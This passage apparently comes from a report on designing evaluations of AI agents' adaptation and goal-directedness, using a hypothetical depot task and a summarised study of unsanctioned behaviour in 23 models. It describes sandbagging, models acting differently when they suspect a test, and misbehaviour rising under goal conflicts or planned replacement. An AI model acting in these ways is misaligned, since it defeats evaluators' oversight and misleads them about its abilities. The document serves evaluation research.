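| Success is low in both the changed and disclosed versions | The model has trouble acting under the new rules, or has stopped pursuing the goal | How well it does on each subtask |
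| Success falls as much in the placebo version as in the changed one | The new appearance may explain the whole gap | Whether simpler changes in appearance have the same effect |
| The model keeps using the recipient's bay after the goal swap | It is holding on to its old goal or repeating a habit | Whether it can state the new goal |
| The model revises its approach well but still fails | It responds to the change but lacks time or skill | Whether a longer time limit helps |

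The evaluator needs to define "about equal" before the test begins. Suppose a gap of less than 10 points is considered too small to matter. With a margin of error of 7.5 points, a measured gap of 2 points means the real gap is probably between −5.5 and 9.5, so the evaluator can call the versions about equal. If the measured gap is 6 points, the real gap could be as large as 13.5, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

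Even the best pattern of results shows only that the model can adapt while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. To test whether the model's behavior depends on the value of the outcome, the evaluator would need another version in which the deliveries stop mattering, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. None of these results shows that a model is safe, and even a large gap could shrink with a better harness or further training.

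### A model for varying environments

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most systematic example of changing an environment to study propensity. It measured unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models across 11 simulated workplaces. Unsanctioned behaviour means actions that a model takes on its own and that violate norms or people's intentions. In one workplace, for example, an assistant could fail to send an email when an employee had asked it to.

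The researchers varied 12 features of these workplaces independently. Six were strategic features, such as whether the unsanctioned action would work, which should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. They fixed their main questions and analysis in advance and collected 628,653 samples.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an action:

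odds = exp(b + c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>12</sub>).

Here b depends on the model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature. If giving the model a goal has an effect of 0.69, it doubles the odds of misbehavior. That would raise a 5% rate of misbehavior to about 9.5%, and a 50% rate to 67%.

Evaluators could also report the adaptation gap on the same scale. A fall in success from 95% to 85% and one from 55% to 45% are both gaps of 10 percentage points, but the first divides the odds of success by about 3.4 and the second by only 1.5. Reporting both the change in points and the change in odds would make it easier to compare strong and weak models.

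The main effects were:

| Feature | Type | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions give the AI a goal | Strategic | Large, usually an increase |
| The AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Strategic | Large, usually an increase |
| Someone plans to replace or restrict the AI | Strategic | Less consistent |
| The unsanctioned action would work | Strategic | Small |
| The instructions discourage misaligned actions | Non-strategic | Large, usually a decrease |
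| The instructions encourage independence or consulting people | Non-strategic | Large, usually in the direction of the instruction |
| The workplace contains irrelevant material | Non-strategic | Varied between developers |

Of the clear effects that goals or goal conflicts had, 92% were increases. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this isn't necessarily sinister. In the workplace where the newest Claude models reacted most strongly, they often held back the email to ask the user for clarification.

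To compare the two types of feature, Järviniemi and colleagues calculated how much better they could predict behaviour using the strategic features alone (A), the non-strategic features alone (B) and all 12 together (C). The strategic share was then

(A − B + C) / 2C.

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, for example, the strategic share would be 55%. The measured share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

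Whether the action would work had only a small effect on how often the models misbehaved, which is the most interesting result for a test of goal-directedness. A system that misbehaves to bring about some outcome should do so less often when misbehaving can't achieve it. The researchers take the result as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They add that the models may not have understood whether the action would work, since the scenarios made this less obvious than the goal conflicts. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so later models may behave differently.

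The irrelevant material served much the same purpose as a placebo change. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. An evaluator who tested only one company's models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about models in general.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against a mistake they call circular analysis. Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare at first that they had to revise their workplaces to produce more of it. A researcher might revise only the version with a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour would probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher had picked an unusually high result. To reduce this problem, the team tried their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

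Adaptation tests can also show a false drop in performance if the evaluator chooses the rule change that gave the lowest score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% before the rules change and stays at 90% under each of three possible changes. If the evaluator runs each change five times and keeps the lowest score, that score will average about 79%, a drop of 11 points that comes only from the selection. The evaluator can avoid this by running the chosen change again and scoring only the new attempts.

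### Useful skills and unassigned goals

A high adaptation score is weak evidence of danger because developers train models to adapt. An agent that gives up whenever a program moves a menu or renames a file isn't much use. Training on AGNI's changed tasks made a small model much better at coping with them, and a developer could train a model this way just to make a more reliable product. Treating every high score as a warning would mostly flag companies' most useful models.

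It makes more sense to consider adaptation together with other abilities. A model that adapts well but knows little about cyberattacks is less worrying than one that is good at both. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats long-range autonomy in a similar way, requiring an extra safeguards report for it only if the model also has a High or Critical capability.

The depot test also provides little evidence about goals that nobody assigned. The agent delivers parcels because it is instructed to, and it may not adapt in pursuit of any other goal. The propensity study gives some support for this possibility, since simply stating a goal in the instructions had one of the largest effects on behaviour.

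An evaluator could look for unassigned goals by choosing a harmless outcome that the instructions don't mention, such as leaving the depot's records in alphabetical order. If the agent tends to produce this outcome, the evaluator changes which actions lead to it. An agent that finds a new way to keep the records in order may be pursuing that outcome, although it may also have learned that tidy records are part of good work. This approach tests only the outcomes the evaluator thinks of, so finding nothing doesn't show that an agent has no goals of its own.

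### Recognising the test or holding back

A model may detect that the depot is a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues searched some models' reasoning for statements that the model was being tested, which they could do only for models whose reasoning was consistently available. These statements appeared most often in the reasoning of the most recent Claude models.

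The researchers then examined which features made three Claude 4.5 models more likely to suspect a test. Goal conflicts and threats, which the scenarios often described at length, changed the odds of suspicion by a factor of two at most. Subtler features, such as whether an action would work, had effects of similar size. So changing the consequences of a model's actions may also affect how much the situation seems like a test.

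In the depot, the evaluator can count how often the agent says it may be in a test in each version. If it says this in 5% of original sessions and 25% of changed ones, suspicion may explain some of the difference in success. If the placebo version makes the agent equally suspicious, comparing the changed version with the placebo removes part of this effect. But an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it, so a low count may only mean that its visible reasoning is incomplete.

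Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI defines it as the ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in ways that differ significantly from performance under real conditions. Suppose a model could succeed 90% of the time in the original depot and 85% of the time after the change. If it holds back to 50% in both, the 5-point gap disappears. If it holds back only after the change, the gap grows to 40 points, and the model looks as if it can't adapt. Measuring its performance on subtasks wouldn't reveal the sandbagging if it held back on those too.

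OpenAI proposes either finding a way to overcome sandbagging or using a conservative upper limit on what the model could do. In the depot, a conservative evaluator could assume the model would do as well after an unannounced change as in the original version. If the model's original score also looks suspiciously low, the evaluator needs other evidence.

Records of ordinary use could show that an agent adapts much better at work than it did in the test. Agents meet unannounced changes whenever someone updates a program or moves a file, and a model is less likely to mistake real work for a test. These records can't replace an experiment because they lack matched original and placebo versions. Google already uses information from monitoring released models in its risk assessments.

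### Keeping the test fresh

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but also lets developers train models on it. Models can learn to recognize even small details of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the most capable models behaved slightly differently when the instructions used a certain label for the models' private reasoning. This label is common in published safety tests, and some researchers suspect that models have learned to associate it with being tested.

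Changing the lanes at random helps only a little if a model has already trained on thousands of depots, because its training will have covered layout changes even if it didn't include the new layout. When a new model does much better on a published adaptation test, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, the score alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on similar tasks.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of practice by running published tasks alongside new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty. Suppose a model from before the publication date succeeds on 60% of each set, while a newer one succeeds on 85% of the published tasks and 70% of the new ones. The newer model has improved by 10 percentage points on tasks it can't have practised. The other 15 points on the published set probably come from familiarity.

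New tasks take work to produce. At two to four Risk Reports a year, an evaluator who used each pair only once would need 280 to 560 new pairs a year. An automated system like AGNI could write them, but its changes might become predictable. Commissioning tasks from several independent teams would make the changes harder to anticipate, and the evaluator could check whether a model does unusually well on one team's tasks.
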